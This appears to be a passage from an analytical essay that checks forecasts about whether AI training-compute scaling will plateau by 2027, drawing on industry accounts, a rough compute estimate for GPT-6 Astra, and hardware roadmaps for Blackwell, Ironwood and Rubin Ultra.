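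Some evidence from inside the industry supports him. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) says he spent a year at Microsoft supporting a very large training run, for which Microsoft and OpenAI built a massive supercomputer. The run was meant to produce the successor to GPT-4, but he says the resulting model "wasn't very good", and he concludes that extremely large models are not worth their cost. This is one engineer's account of one model, but it fits OpenAI's later decision to use much less training compute for GPT-5 than xAI used for Grok 4.

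### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Dettmers had suggested on social media that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau, with no meaningful improvements after it. By December 2026 that had clearly not happened. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 had risen enormously, and progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had sped up.

These results do not settle whether scaling was the cause. Fu's supporters can point to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. According to The Next Web (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the number as "100K+", which could mean chips or racks of 72 chips. That many racks would hold over seven million chips, far more than any known training cluster, so he probably meant chips. Huang had an interest in crediting his product, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of Astra's improvement came from the hardware.

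If the run used about 100,000 chips, it may have been fairly small. Running at 20% of an 8-bit peak of about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, those chips would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is less than twice the estimate for Grok 4 and only about a third of what fourfold annual growth would imply for September 2026. The 100 days and 20% utilisation are guesses, and "100K+" could mean a much larger number. But models could have improved a great deal in 2026 without much growth in training compute, in which case Dettmers would be wrong about progress but possibly right about scaling.

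Dettmers expects gains from better racks to end by the end of 2027. Nvidia's H100 servers usually connected eight chips closely enough to work almost as one, while its Blackwell racks connect 72, so a large model can spread over many chips without long waits for data. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects still larger systems, with Google's Ironwood in 2026 and Nvidia's Rubin Ultra in 2027, though he doubts that companies will build Rubin Ultra systems at scale before late 2028 or 2029. If Nesov is right, gains from better racks will continue past 2027.

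The longer version of his forecast for scaling also ends in December 2027. It would come true only if larger training runs became physically infeasible by then, not just poor value. That looks unlikely. Epoch AI found that the supply of chips is still growing quickly, and companies are building data centres that will open in 2028. They could still decide that larger runs are not worth the money, but that would be closer to what Lockwood reports than to a physical limit.
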